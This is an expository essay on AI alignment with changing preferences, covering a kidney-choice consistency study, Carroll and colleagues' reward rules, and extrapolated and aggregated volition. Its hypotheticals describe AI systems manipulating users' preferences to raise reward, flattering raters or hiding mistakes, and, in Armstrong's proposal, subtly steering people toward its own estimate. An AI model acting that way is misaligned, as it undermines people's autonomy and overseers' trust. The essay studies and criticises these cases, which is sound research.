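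Choosing the baseline is harder. Kanwal and Tran suggest that it might be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. They admit that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person's existing path involves something like addiction or discrimination. For example, a man might gamble more each year without the AI. If the AI helped him lose interest in gambling, it would move his preferences away from that baseline, so a strict limit on such changes could forbid the help. If the baseline were the advice of a good counsellor, the same help would be acceptable. But the designers can't choose the counsellor over the friends who take him to the casino without first deciding which of his possible future preferences would be better for him.

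## Which moment's preferences should count

An AI has to choose which moment's preferences to count even if it has no influence over what people want, because people change their minds for their own reasons. They also sometimes give different answers to the same question without changing their minds. The AI should probably follow real changes of mind and ignore these inconsistencies, if it can tell them apart.

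### How often people change their answers

In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues measured how steady people's moral judgements are over several days. They asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient: child dependents, years of life the transplant would add, years on the waiting list, working hours expected afterwards, the chance of rejecting the kidney, obesity, past drinking and past violent crimes.

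Each session contained 60 such choices, and sessions were about two days apart. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, with the facts and the patients in a random order so that people wouldn't recognise the repeats. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions, and 132 of these completed all five sessions.

On average, people departed from their own usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time. They were most consistent when nearly all the facts favoured one patient. In one of the harder pairs, patient A had waited longer (nine years against seven) and had fewer convictions (none against two), but patient B had more children (four against two) and would gain more years of life (15 against 10).

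Much of this could happen without any change in preferences. People changed their answers more often when their other choices suggested that they valued the two options about equally, as the noisy-choice model predicts. The researchers take this as a sign that the changes aren't just random, because they depend on how hard people found the choice, but random noise can also increase with difficulty.

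The researchers also looked for changes in how people decided. They fitted a simple statistical model to each person's 60 answers from each session, then compared the models' predictions on 10,000 random pairs of patients. The predictions agreed less when the sessions were further apart, although the relationship was weak (a rank correlation of −0.12). Sixty answers give only a rough idea of how someone weighs eight facts, so two models of the same woman would differ somewhat even if she never changed. But this imprecision doesn't easily explain why agreement fell with time.

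Splitting the participants at the median on both measures produced four groups.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Models from successive sessions | People | What happened over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | 147 | They relied more and more on the fact that mattered most to them |
| Steady | Changing | 49 | They did the same, but began by using more facts |
| Unsteady | Steady | 55 | They kept using many facts in much the same way |
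| Unsteady | Changing | 153 | They kept using many facts, but changed how much each one counted |

Keswani and colleagues then trained AI models to predict people's choices. One kind of neural network, trained separately on each person, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unsteady on both measures than for people who were steady on both. The gap was 5 points for a small language model trained on everyone's answers, but that model made more errors in every group. For the people who were unsteady on both measures, a network trained on one session also became less accurate as they answered more questions in later sessions, a decline that was clear in three of four tests.

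Part of the gap between the groups is unavoidable. If someone reverses a fifth of her answers, even a perfect model of her usual choices will be wrong a fifth of the time. But a constant rate of reversals wouldn't make the errors increase over time, so some of these people were probably changing how they decided.

Keswani and colleagues think that an AI should follow changes that come from reflection or new values, and ignore changes that come from tiredness or inattention. People who came to rely on a single fact may have worked out what mattered most to them, or they may have got bored and stopped reading the other seven. The AI should use their later answers in the first case and their earlier ones in the second. Choices alone don't show which happened, so the AI needs an error model here too, and the researchers suggest also asking people for their reasons. Their participants were laypeople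 judging imaginary patients over two weeks at most, and preferences may change much more over decades.

### A model in which preferences change

An AI that could recognise every real change of mind would still need a rule for responding to one. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order her a burger. The assistant can follow her earlier preference or her present one. If its developers had trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it might instead soothe her worries about her health until she was happy to eat badly.

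To compare the possible rules, Carroll and colleagues use a model in which the AI's actions affect both the world and the person. In simplified notation,

(x_{t+1}, θ_{t+1}) ~ T(· | x_t, θ_t, a_t)

The symbols are the same as in Kanwal and Tran's model, with T for the probabilities of what comes next, except that θ_t is now the person's whole state of mind. It includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences, because current methods of learning preferences can't fully separate them. Each possible state of mind θ has its own reward function, R_θ(x_t, a_t, x_{t+1}), which scores what happens at a step. Each step therefore has a score for every state of mind the person could be in, instead of the single score used in ordinary reinforcement learning, and someone has to decide which scores the AI should add up.

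Suppose an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist at the next step, while doing nothing leaves his outlook unchanged.

| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Score from Bob as he was | 10 | −100 |
| Score from Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

The most obvious rule is to score each step by the preferences Bob has at that step, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward. The first exposure scores −100 because the original Bob hates it, and each later one scores 100 by the changed Bob's preferences. Over two steps, showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 + 100 = 0, and doing nothing scores 20. Over three steps the scores are 100 and 30, and over ten steps they are 800 and 100. An AI that plans more than two steps ahead will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

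Even if these scores are right, concluding that Bob is better off on balance assumes that we can add scores over time, and that a point means the same to him before and after the change. Another example from Carroll and colleagues makes this assumption look doubtful. We can imagine it as an app that puts a man in a mood in which he scores everything 20 points higher. In his normal mood, he gives 5 to being left alone and 0 to using the app. In the altered mood, he gives them 25 and 20. Leaving him alone for all ten steps earns the AI 50 points. If it keeps him on the app for nine steps and leaves him alone for the last, it earns 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185. Real-time reward therefore favours keeping him on the app, even though he would rather be left alone in either mood.

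### Holding people to their first preferences

A rule called initial reward avoids this by scoring every step by the preferences Bob had at the start. The original Bob gives conspiracy theories −100 no matter how long they continue, so the AI leaves him alone.

This works only if Bob is in a good state of mind when the AI learns his preferences. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, the AI will keep showing him the material. If he then recovers by chance, it will convert him again, against his wishes at the time. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They also describe a therapy chatbot that learns a patient's preferences while he still approves of his unhealthy habits of thought. The chatbot might keep encouraging those habits after he would otherwise have begun to question them.

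Initial reward can also give the AI a reason to change someone. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, though it wouldn't make him happy. Left to himself, he doesn't pursue it. An AI that serves his initial preferences will persuade him to become a poet. He then hates the life and scores it at −10 per step, but the AI keeps encouraging him because the original Derek would have wanted it to. Even a score of −10,000 wouldn't change the AI's choice, since the later Derek's scores don't count.

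Judging every step by Derek's preferences at the end, a rule called final reward, has a stranger result. The AI keeps him writing until the last step and then stops encouraging him. He gives up poetry, recovers his old ambition, and approves of all the years of writing he hated at the time. Under the same rule, the AI shows Bob conspiracy theories even if there is only one step, because that step is judged by the preferences he has once he believes them.

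### Eight rules compared

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules in all.

| Rule | Whose preferences score each step | Why it seems reasonable | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at that step | She is the one living through it | The AI gains by making her easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | The AI gains by winning her over before the end, by any means |
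| Initial reward | The person's at the start | The AI shouldn't gain from changes that it ignores | Lock-in, or a later life that she hates |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would probably have had at that step without the AI | She can change in her own way | The AI can't help her improve on that path, and it still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at that step, but the AI must leave the course of her preferences as it would have been | It rules out influence | The AI may have almost nothing left to do |
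| Myopic reward | The person's at that step, and the AI ignores all later steps | The AI can't plan to profit from changing her | Some influence pays at once, and the AI is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | If it is correct, the AI should follow it | Someone has to choose it, and following it may still lead her away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every set that she could come to have, all of which must rate the AI's policy at least as highly as doing nothing | No version of her loses | Doing nothing may be the only policy that passes |

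Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is an example of privileged reward. Natural shifts reward resembles the imagined envelope that Armstrong, Leike and colleagues proposed, because both use what people would have wanted without the AI.

Existing systems resemble some of these rules. A video site that maximises clicks over time comes close to real-time reward, because each click comes from the user as she is at that moment. Training a chatbot on ratings is more like final reward, because the rater judges an answer after reading it. The chatbot can therefore get a higher rating by flattering her or hiding a mistake. The comparisons depend on idealised assumptions, such as that the system can detect someone's state of mind. Without those assumptions, the system learns an arbitrary mixture of different people's preferences at different times, which is unlikely to be better.

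Developers can easily make an AI plan less far ahead, and an AI that looked only two steps ahead would leave Bob alone. But some kinds of influence bring immediate rewards. A misleading headline gets a click now and makes the reader trust the site less later, so only a system that looks further ahead has an incentive to avoid it. YouTube explored longer planning partly to reduce clickbait, but the same change might also reward a system for getting viewers addicted, which takes more steps. It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is effectively planning. Suppose a system chooses one video at a time, based on how long it expects the viewer to stay in that session. If its developers keep retraining it on the results, it can, under ideal conditions, end up behaving like a system that plans the entire session.

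### Changes that every version of the person accepts

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own attempt to allow good influence without having to define it. They call a policy π unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_0) for every θ

where π_0 is the policy of always doing nothing and EU_θ is the expected total score according to state of mind θ. Among the policies that pass, the AI chooses one that it can't improve for one θ without making it worse for another. It never has to add one self's points to another's, so it doesn't need a common scale.

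The rule works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. If the AI persuades Taylor to become a cook, Taylor will think cooking was the best choice, and the same is true of teaching. The present Taylor and both future ones agree that staying undecided would be worst, so the AI may encourage either career.

Bob's case shows why the rule often permits nothing. Over ten steps, the original Bob gives a total score of 100 to an AI that does nothing. If the AI shows him conspiracy theories even once, the total falls to 9 × 10 − 100 = −10, so he rejects every policy except doing nothing. In the model, every self that some policy of the AI could bring about has a veto, even before that self exists. This suggests that a more powerful AI would need approval from more selves. For example, an AI able to make a woman hate music would need the approval of her music-hating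 self before teaching her the piano.

Requiring agreement among a person's selves can also permit doubtful methods. In another example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. If an AI frightens him about dehydration until he aims for three, he will drink two. Every version of Charlie would rather he drank two units than one, so this standard allows the AI to frighten him, even though he ends up anxious and still short of his new target. Carroll and colleagues find it hard to judge whether this is acceptable. They also acknowledge that their model doesn't let people directly express preferences about how their preferences change, such as a wish not to be frightened into something.

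### What the theorems show

Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about real-time reward in a simple setting. The person has two possible states of mind, the results of the AI's actions aren't random, and the AI can change the person's state of mind but can't change it back. If the AI can get a higher average score per step after the change than it could without it, and it plans far enough ahead, then every optimal policy changes the person, because the AI loses points once and gains them at every later step. For example, if the change loses 1,000 points and then gains 1 point a step, the AI makes up the loss after 1,000 steps. The theorem doesn't cover Bob, who recovers whenever the AI does nothing, so only the arithmetic supports the result in his case.

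Their other theorem helps defenders of the proposal. It shows that if a rule scores a whole course of events, including the changes in the person's mind, we can rewrite the problem as an ordinary one with a single, unchanging reward function. In the rewritten problem, the state of the world includes everything that has happened so far, and the AI receives its whole score at the end. The same policies are best in both versions. Changing preferences therefore don't prevent anyone from giving an AI a fixed objective. But someone has to choose the rule first, and the theorem applies equally to a rule that favors converting Bob and a rule that favors leaving him alone.

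The case against the eight rules comes mainly from examples with invented numbers. These examples show that each rule can cause bad influence or be too cautious to be useful. They don't show how often this would happen with real people, or that nobody will find a better rule. Carroll and colleagues say only that there may be no straightforward solution.

Their more general argument begins with Diana, who is tired and scrolling through bad news on her couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, but while she is tired, she doesn't want it to. Once she has exercised and feels energetic, she wants it to nudge her every time, even when she is tired and will object. Her scores are the same as Bob's, with nudges in place of conspiracy theories. Many people would approve of nudging Diana and disapprove of converting Bob. But any rule that uses only the scores and the effects of the AI's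 actions must treat both cases the same way, so it will be wrong about one of them.

Carroll and colleagues concede that this depends partly on what the model leaves out. For example, it omits that exercise is healthy and that conspiracy theories are usually false. A defender could add these facts to the inputs and keep the rule fixed. The rule would then have to specify how much health and truth matter when Diana and Bob disagree with their later selves, and their scores don't determine that.

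### Averaging over a person's life

An AI could also combine a person's preferences at different times, much as the proposal already combines different people's:

U(x) = Σ_τ w_τ · u_τ(x)

Here u_τ is the person's utility function at time τ, and w_τ is the weight the AI gives it. This seems fairer than counting only one moment's preferences, but the result depends heavily on the weights. Suppose the AI gives weight w to Bob's current preferences at each step and 1 − w to his original ones. Once he is a conspiracy theorist, each further exposure scores 100w − 100(1 − w), or 200w − 100, while leaving him as he was would have scored 10 a step. At w = 0.5, the AI leaves him alone. At w = 0.6, each exposure after the first scores 20, and the AI converts him if it plans at least 13 steps ahead.

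Comparing the preferences of Bob's earlier and later selves also requires a common scale, just as comparing Ana's with Ben's does. If the original Bob learned how the AI would use his answers, he could protect himself by scoring conspiracy theories at −1,000. The later Bob could then respond by scoring them at 10,000. Carroll and colleagues point out that this escalation has no natural end and would be hard to prevent.

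It isn't obvious how much a person's past preferences should count, if at all. A woman of 50 may feel no duty to pursue the career she planned at 15, but she may still feel bound by a promise she made at 40, even if she would no longer make it.

Future selves are harder to account for because some choices change the person who makes them. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to have a child. She now rates having one at 0.3 and not having one at 0.7. If she became a parent, she would rate the same options at 0.9 and 0.2. If she stayed childless, she would rate them at 0.3 and 0.8. Suppose also that an AI gives equal weight to her present self and one future self.

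| Future self that the AI counts | Having a child | Not having a child |
|---|---|---|
| The one that each choice would produce | 0.60 | **0.75** |
| The parent, for both choices | **0.60** | 0.45 |
| The childless woman, for both choices | 0.30 | **0.75** |

When a woman is deciding whether to become a parent, her decision determines which future self will exist, so the AI can't discover beforehand which self's preferences to use. She may also be unable to predict the ratings she would give as a parent, since she has never been one. The AI could avoid choosing between the two possible selves by giving both some weight, but it isn't clear why the preferences of a self who will never exist should matter.

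Philosophers have written books about such problems, including L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) and Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). Carroll and colleagues cite both to support their view that there may be no single correct way to account for a person's changing preferences.

### Learning the preferences again

A more practical answer is for the AI to relearn people's preferences at intervals, as Hibbard's agent does. This should work well for changes the AI didn't cause. In the kidney study, models of the people with the least stable preferences got worse as their training data aged, and new data would probably have helped. Regular updates also let people correct an early mistake before the AI has acted on it for years.

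Regularly updating the AI to follow Bob's latest preferences doesn't solve his problem. The AI leaves him alone while he has his original outlook, but if he is a conspiracy theorist when it updates, it starts showing him conspiracy theories and keeps doing so. A friend might have talked him into them that week, and he would soon have recovered if the AI had done nothing. Instead, at the next update he sincerely asks for more. Carroll and colleagues therefore warn that retraining may not end lock-in, because people who have been influenced may endorse their present state again.

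Derek does even worse under this rule, although the AI is right at each update about what he currently wants. The AI encourages him to become a poet, finds at the next update that he hates being one, and stops. He then gives up poetry and regains his ambition, so at the following update the AI encourages him again.

The designers could make the AI stop influencing people for a while before each update. This would work for Bob, since his original outlook returns when the AI does nothing. It wouldn't help people whose preferences had changed permanently, and after many years perhaps nobody would remember what they had wanted before.

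Updating can also affect a whole population. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a feedback loop in which language models learn people's beliefs from data, repeat those beliefs to users, and then learn them again from what users write next. The paper uses "lock-in" for a state in which a set of ideas, values or beliefs becomes dominant and stays dominant. It hypothesizes that this loop will eventually lead a population to agree on false beliefs.

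This could happen even if the AI always measured people's opinions correctly. Suppose three people rate a policy at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The AI learns the average, 0.5, and tells it to all three, and each of them moves a fifth of the way towards it. The AI then repeats the process with their new ratings. After ten rounds, the ratings are about 0.47, 0.50 and 0.53. The average hasn't changed, so the AI's estimate was correct in every round, but the disagreement has almost gone. If the right rating was 0.8, the one person who gave it has been persuaded to lower it to about 0.53.

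*The Lock-in Hypothesis* formally models the loop, with people and AI revising their beliefs in response to evidence. It also reports that diversity fell suddenly and stayed lower after OpenAI released new versions of its GPT language models, and presents this as the first real-world evidence that such a loop reinforces users' beliefs. The timing fits the hypothesis but doesn't establish the cause, since a new version may also attract different users or lead people to use it for different tasks. The fall in diversity could also be harmless if people were giving up mistaken beliefs, so showing that they were converging on false ones would take separate evidence.

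## What people would want on reflection, and who chooses the procedure

Most of the rules compared so far take people's preferences as they are, were or will be. But many preferences rest on mistakes, haste or a passing mood, and these may be the ones most likely to change. What people would want if they knew more and thought longer might be a steadier target. Philosophers call the step from actual wants to these improved ones idealisation. Yudkowsky called the result a person's extrapolated volition.

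### From decisions to volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* introduces the idea with an example of two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that it is there, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but Yudkowsky said that Fred's volition is to have box B, because Fred would have asked for it if he had known where the diamond was.

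Knowing more is one of four changes the AI would imagine making to people. Another is thinking faster. Someone might plan to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but see a much simpler way after another week's thought. The third is being more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred, but claims he is doing it because Steve hurts people. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his own. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky left the murder out of Fred's volition. The last change is having "grown up farther together". People form many of their views by talking to one another, so the AI has to predict those conversations too.

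In principle, the AI predicts how each person's opinions would change if she gained new knowledge, spent a year thinking, or grew up for another fifty years. It can't predict this exactly, so it estimates. It might conclude with 99% confidence that between 78% and 82% of people would agree to some proposal.

Yudkowsky suggested three measures of how far the AI should trust such predictions. Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is, as when the AI can predict only a 30% chance that a woman will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is conflict within the wish. For example, she might refuse the banana if she got it and complain if she didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to her as she is now. At a short distance, she would agree as soon as she heard the reason, as Fred would about the boxes. At a medium distance, she would need a long education first, and at a long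 distance, she would find the wish incomprehensible.

The AI then looks for coherence, which means strong agreement among people's extrapolated wishes. It doesn't simply count votes, because Yudkowsky thought that a strong, clear wish of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60%. He gave no formula, but for illustration, multiplying the share of people by the strength of their wish gives 0.09 for 10% at a strength of 0.9, and 0.06 for 60% at a strength of 0.1.

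Preventing something requires less agreement than bringing it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's very distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive could follow. The AI shouldn't fill people's lives with cheesecake on that basis, but it probably should stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. When spread and muddle are too high, the AI leaves the question open and calls a programmer, or it shuts down.

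This partly answers the moving-target objection, because the AI keeps people's options open wherever it can't predict what they will come to want. But Yudkowsky called the three measures ad hoc and expected to replace them. A strict limit on distance would keep the AI close to what people want now, including their mistakes, while a loose one would let it act on wishes they would reject if they heard them. He thought a human friend should stop as soon as Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, since people predict each other badly and enjoy running each other's lives. He allowed an AI to go further, since he thought that someone who gives Fred a genie that will grant a deadly wish after a few warnings has more or less killed him.

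### Combining people's values as they are

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel was wary of letting a machine overrule Fred. In *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, Goertzel (2010) changed the murder in the story to a marriage. Fred decides to marry Susie and says it is because she is clever and attractive, but the real reason is that she reminds him of his mother. If that resemblance didn't attract him, the match would disgust him. By the same reasoning that ruled out killing Steve, marrying Susie isn't part of Fred's volition. Goertzel expected most people to distrust any being that imposed such a conclusion on them and told them it was what they really wanted.

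The two cases differ partly because Steve would die, which is a reason to stop Fred whatever his volition is. Yudkowsky also imagined the AI choosing a few background rules for everyone, like laws of nature, and leaving the details of individual lives alone. Such an AI would probably let the wedding go ahead. But he considered this a guess about what people would want and kept it out of the initial design.

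Goertzel's alternative starts with what people already want and believe. He considers goals and beliefs together because many goals make sense only given certain beliefs. The AI looks for one set of goals and beliefs to represent the population. A good set is logically consistent and compact, resembles people's own sets on average, and contains beliefs that the evidence supports.

These aims can conflict. Suppose set A scores 1.0 for consistency and 0.6 for similarity to people's own sets, set B scores 0.7 and 0.8, and the sets are otherwise equal. If the two scores have equal weight, A's average is higher, at 0.80 to 0.75. If similarity counts twice as much as consistency, B's is higher, at about 0.77 to 0.73. Besides the weights, the designers have to choose the type of average, the logic, the measure of compactness and the standard of evidence. Goertzel called this freedom "a feature not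 a bug", since different groups could apply the method and argue about the settings. He suspected that extrapolated volition would need just as many settings if anyone stated it as precisely, and that one of them might determine whether Fred "really" wants to marry Susie.

He had a technical reason for staying close to people's actual views. In experiments with a reasoning program, he repaired inconsistent sets of beliefs by replacing one belief at a time with another that fitted the rest better. Sometimes the result was very different from the original set, even though there was a consistent set close to the original. People aren't lists of statements, so this is only a hint about them, but it suggests that a series of sensible improvements can end far from where it started.

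An AI using Goertzel's method would change its aims as humanity changed, and people would outgrow their illusions themselves. He accepted that the AI would probably also take on more of humanity's bad side. As a mild form of idealisation, he suggested counting only the goals and beliefs that people show in a reflective frame of mind, which would exclude those they show in a fit of rage.

Some readers took the method for simple averaging. According to LessWrong's *Coherent Blended Volition*, Goertzel introduced that name in 2012 to clarify that he meant a "conceptual blend" of different values, a term borrowed from research on creativity. Designers would still have to say what makes one blend better than another.

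### Whether reflection converges

Aggregated volition changes whenever people's preferences change. Extrapolating what people would want on reflection offers more stability, but only if reflection leads to a definite result. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* uses extrapolation to explain what the word "right" means. For each person at a given moment, "right" refers to the result of extrapolating her as she is then, which is fixed even though nobody can work it out. Drugging her wouldn't change the correct answer, as with the first of Yudkowsky's two calculators.

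This account is close to ideal-adviser theories in philosophy, which define what is good for a person as what a better-informed and more rational version of her would want. The main objections to those theories also apply to an AI that tries to follow such an adviser.

The adviser may be too strange to trust. To know everything relevant to a woman's choices, it would need a mind far larger than any human one. Suppose it shows her its ideal world, full of tiny mirrors that reflect light in elaborate patterns, and can explain their appeal only by vaguely comparing it to happiness. She could have a field of playing puppies instead. By definition, she would want the mirrors if she became the adviser, but she can't tell whether it has found something precious or gone mad. Yudkowsky's limit on distance is the best reply, because an AI that didn't act on incomprehensible wishes would choose the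 puppies. But the limit could be too strict. In an example on Arbital, ancient Greeks tell an AI to promote virtues such as a glorious death in battle, and a very strict limit might exclude the arguments that would have changed their minds.

The adviser also has to compare lives that one person may be unable to understand together. Someone who remembers years of luxury can't enjoy a plain meal the way a villager who has never eaten anything else can, so living one life may distort her view of the other. A defender could imagine separate versions of the woman living each life and reporting back, but comparing their reports would require a common scale, just as comparing reports from different people does. This difficulty hardly arises for small corrections such as the one about Fred's boxes.

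The order in which a person learns things may also affect what she would want on reflection. Suppose a novel contains no false statements or bad logic but turns most of its readers into egoists. She may later find the case for charity weak if she reads the novel at 18, but find the novel shallow if she first spends ten years helping other people. These two versions of her may never agree, even if both eventually read and experience everything. Defenders can hope that such differences shrink as people learn more. If they don't, the AI could act only on conclusions she would reach in almost any order, which is roughly what the measure of spread is for, though nobody knows how many such conclusions there are.

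Arbital adds that the AI must separate valid arguments from things that merely change people's minds, such as a rotating pattern of pixels that hacks the brain. It would tell them apart by a standard that people themselves endorse. This excludes the pixels but doesn't settle the case of the novel, because the woman would call its effect brainwashing before reading it and insight afterwards.

It is hard to see what could make one form of idealisation the correct one. Knowing more facts would correct mistakes like Fred's, but it wouldn't determine how much a simple principle should count against a strong intuition. If the woman's present attitudes determine which idealisation is correct, her opinions about reflection take priority over all her other wishes, and those opinions can't be mistaken. If her idealised attitudes determine it, the argument is circular, like using the best voting system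 to choose the best voting system. Her later approval wouldn't show that the idealisation was correct, since brainwashing could also produce approval.

There is also no obvious place to stop. If ten copies of her thought about a question for a thousand years, a hundred copies could spend a billion years checking their work. A defender can reply that many useful ideas have vague edges. Some men are clearly bald, although nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man has to lose to be bald. Similarly, every reasonable idealisation would give Fred box B. The vagueness matters only when reasonable idealisations disagree, and then somebody has to choose between them.

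### Someone has to choose first

Somebody also has to choose the error model, the contexts, the weights and the moment of evaluation in U(x). A further procedure could make these choices, but somebody would have to choose its error model and weights. Critics conclude that a fixed procedure only moves the value judgement to an earlier step, where somebody makes it with the values of that time.

In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute groups the choices under three headings: standing (whose views the AI includes), measurement (how it finds out what those views are), and aggregation (how it combines them). Baum thinks designers often want an AI to consult society because it seems unfair to impose their own values, or because they would rather not think about ethics. He argues that consulting society doesn't let them avoid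 imposing their values or thinking about ethics, because society has no single view until someone has made these three decisions, and different decisions produce very different views.

Designers also can't leave the decisions to the AI, because a process that works out whose preferences should count has to start with some people's preferences. For example, women in the United States first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

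Such decisions arise even for a self-driving car. One study that Baum cites found that a car's energy use per mile could vary by 13% depending on its programming. If the car learns to drive from its passengers, it may favour speed, and the people affected by the pollution have no say. Children are a harder case. About a quarter of the world's population is under 15, and young people differ from their elders on some questions, such as the acceptance of gay people. Leaving out violent and antisocial people is also harder than it may seem, because someone has to decide who they are, and ideas about madness have changed greatly over the centuries.

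These problems don't justify writing the values in by hand because, as Baum points out, designers who do that must also decide whether to count future generations or the AI itself. He thinks these decisions can matter more than whether the AI consults society.

Other people may try to influence the result after the designers have finished. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that people could try to bias an AI that follows society's values by changing those values. In the extreme, they could change who belongs to the society, through fertility policy or even genocide. Baum proposes governance to counter bad manipulation and encourage good manipulation, but telling them apart requires another moral judgement.

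An AI that served only one person would avoid some of these problems, but it would still have to combine that person's values. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik distinguish social aggregation, which deals with differences between people, from moral aggregation, which combines several values, or several possibilities about the facts, in one decision. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites them for the point that aggregating people's preferences may only move the moral choices elsewhere.

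Großmann argues that human values don't define a unique, static target. Designers have to choose the AI's target, find out what people want, work out what the AI's actions will lead to, and deal with changes in the target, some of which the AI will cause. He doubts that even precise knowledge of people's intentions would be enough. An AI might help a drug company improve how a protein binds, which seems harmless until a new germ appears that relies on a very similar interaction.

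He also wants designers to specify the target before the AI acts, since otherwise anyone can look at a bad result and say that nobody intended it. He imagines an AI that invented the transformer, the design behind current language models, in the year 2000. If transformers eventually did great harm, the AI would fail a test based on results, even though it had done exactly what people wanted at the time. This is a good argument for committing to something in advance, but designers could commit to a procedure instead of a fixed set of values, and judge the AI by what the procedure returned at the time the AI acted.

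Großmann discusses a similar proposal, in which AI follows principles produced by a fair process. He objects that this replaces the problem of finding the right values with the problem of defining a fair process. But the second problem may be easier, since people who disagree about religion can often agree on how to run an election. Großmann grants that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. For broader aims, it matters how much the results of reasonable procedures would differ, and he doesn't measure this.

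### Letting people's own preferences settle it

People have some views about how an AI should interpret and combine their preferences, and the AI could use these meta-preferences to choose its procedure. Armstrong drew up a detailed plan for this. Since behaviour alone can't reveal what people want, he starts with the mental models they use to imagine situations. "I wish I was rich" compares two situations that differ in one respect, and so does the thought that something would be worse with witnesses around. He calls these partial preferences, and each has a weight that shows how strong it is. The plan turns them into a single utility function for one person at about one time:

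1. The AI collects the person's partial preferences, including those that a short question would bring out. It avoids long stories, which might create preferences that she didn't have.
2. It groups similar preferences together and extends them to situations that she hasn't considered, giving less weight to extreme ones.
3. It puts the results on a common scale and adds them up according to their weights.
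4. Her meta-preferences, such as a wish to be more generous, raise or lower the weights of the preferences they concern.
5. Her preferences about the method itself, such as a liking for simplicity, change how the AI carries out the other steps.

Suppose a woman's wish to look at her phone this evening has a weight of 5 and her wish to read has a weight of 4, but she would like to be someone who reads more. The AI helps her read if this meta-preference raises the weight of reading by half, to 6, but not if it raises it by only a fifth, to 4.8. So the designers have to decide how much influence a meta-preference of a given strength should have.

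Armstrong admits that his method constructs a person's values rather than discovering them, and that it starts from a few arbitrary choices. He chose to build those values from partial preferences, though he says nothing in the universe compels that choice. He also considers combining preferences about one's own identity by something like taking the lowest score, because they seem more fragile than other preferences. He hopes that any sensible set of choices would avoid disaster, since a strong preference against killing everyone would be included in the sum. That seems plausible for the worst outcomes, but two utility functions could both rank extinction very low and still differ on most of what happens if humanity survives. He gave the whole approach a 10% chance of working, or slightly more.

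One reader doubted that standard machine learning could do the second step. A person may value pleasant conscious experiences without any idea which physical systems are conscious, and would probably need philosophy to find out. Armstrong agreed that current methods weren't good enough, but he thought the problem belonged to an earlier stage, in which the AI works out what people's concepts refer to.

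The regress also returns at the highest level, because the AI needs a method the person hasn't chosen to combine their highest meta-preferences. Armstrong uses the standard weighted sum, even if the person rejects it. Some preferences refer to themselves, such as a wish to give less weight to all simple meta-preferences, which is itself a simple meta-preference. Armstrong handles many of these cases by letting each meta-preference apply only to preferences below it, but some cases remain unsolved.

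The most awkward preference is the common wish to reject any values that a machine says are one's own. Armstrong suggests involving people in the construction, so that they are more likely to accept the result. He also considers letting the AI subtly manipulate their preferences towards the result, if the designers are confident that it is safe. This would be a poor solution, because the AI would be changing people to fit its estimate of what they want, and their agreement would no longer be evidence that the estimate was right.

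### A procedure that people can amend

Yudkowsky didn't expect the programmers to get the procedure right. He described coherent extrapolated volition as an "initial dynamic" for working out what people would want to replace it with. They might want a better method of extrapolation, a constitution or no AI at all. If they would want nobody to act on extrapolated wishes, the system would shut itself down.

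He was less sure how easy it should be to change the procedure. Two days after writing his rules about coherence and influence, he decided that they might belong to a later stage, because they could make the programmers' first attempt too hard to replace. He reasoned that if people have to compromise whenever they change the rules, they will find it almost impossible to remove the requirement to compromise.

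A town could face the same difficulty. Suppose 60% of residents want a simple majority to decide everything, including changes to the voting rule, and 40% want to require two thirds. With these same preferences, the town would keep whichever rule it started with, because neither group has enough votes under the other's rule to change it.

Yudkowsky accepted that different initial procedures might lead to different final ones, each best by its own standard. He didn't mind, as long as people ended up somewhere good to live. He preferred to start with humanity's combined wishes because he thought people could later decide to give each individual her own wish, whereas a system of separate wishes could never rewrite the rules everyone shared.

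If a procedure can change everything, its own protections can be removed too. Yudkowsky thought that if 80% of people turned out to be selfish even after reflection, they might vote to exclude the other 20%. He refused to prevent this with a list of rights, since he expected that at least three of any ten he wrote would be wrong. He considered appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. Such a judge could stop a disaster, but could also lock in the prejudices of the day. Even many opponents of slavery in 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage if they had seen the America of 2000.

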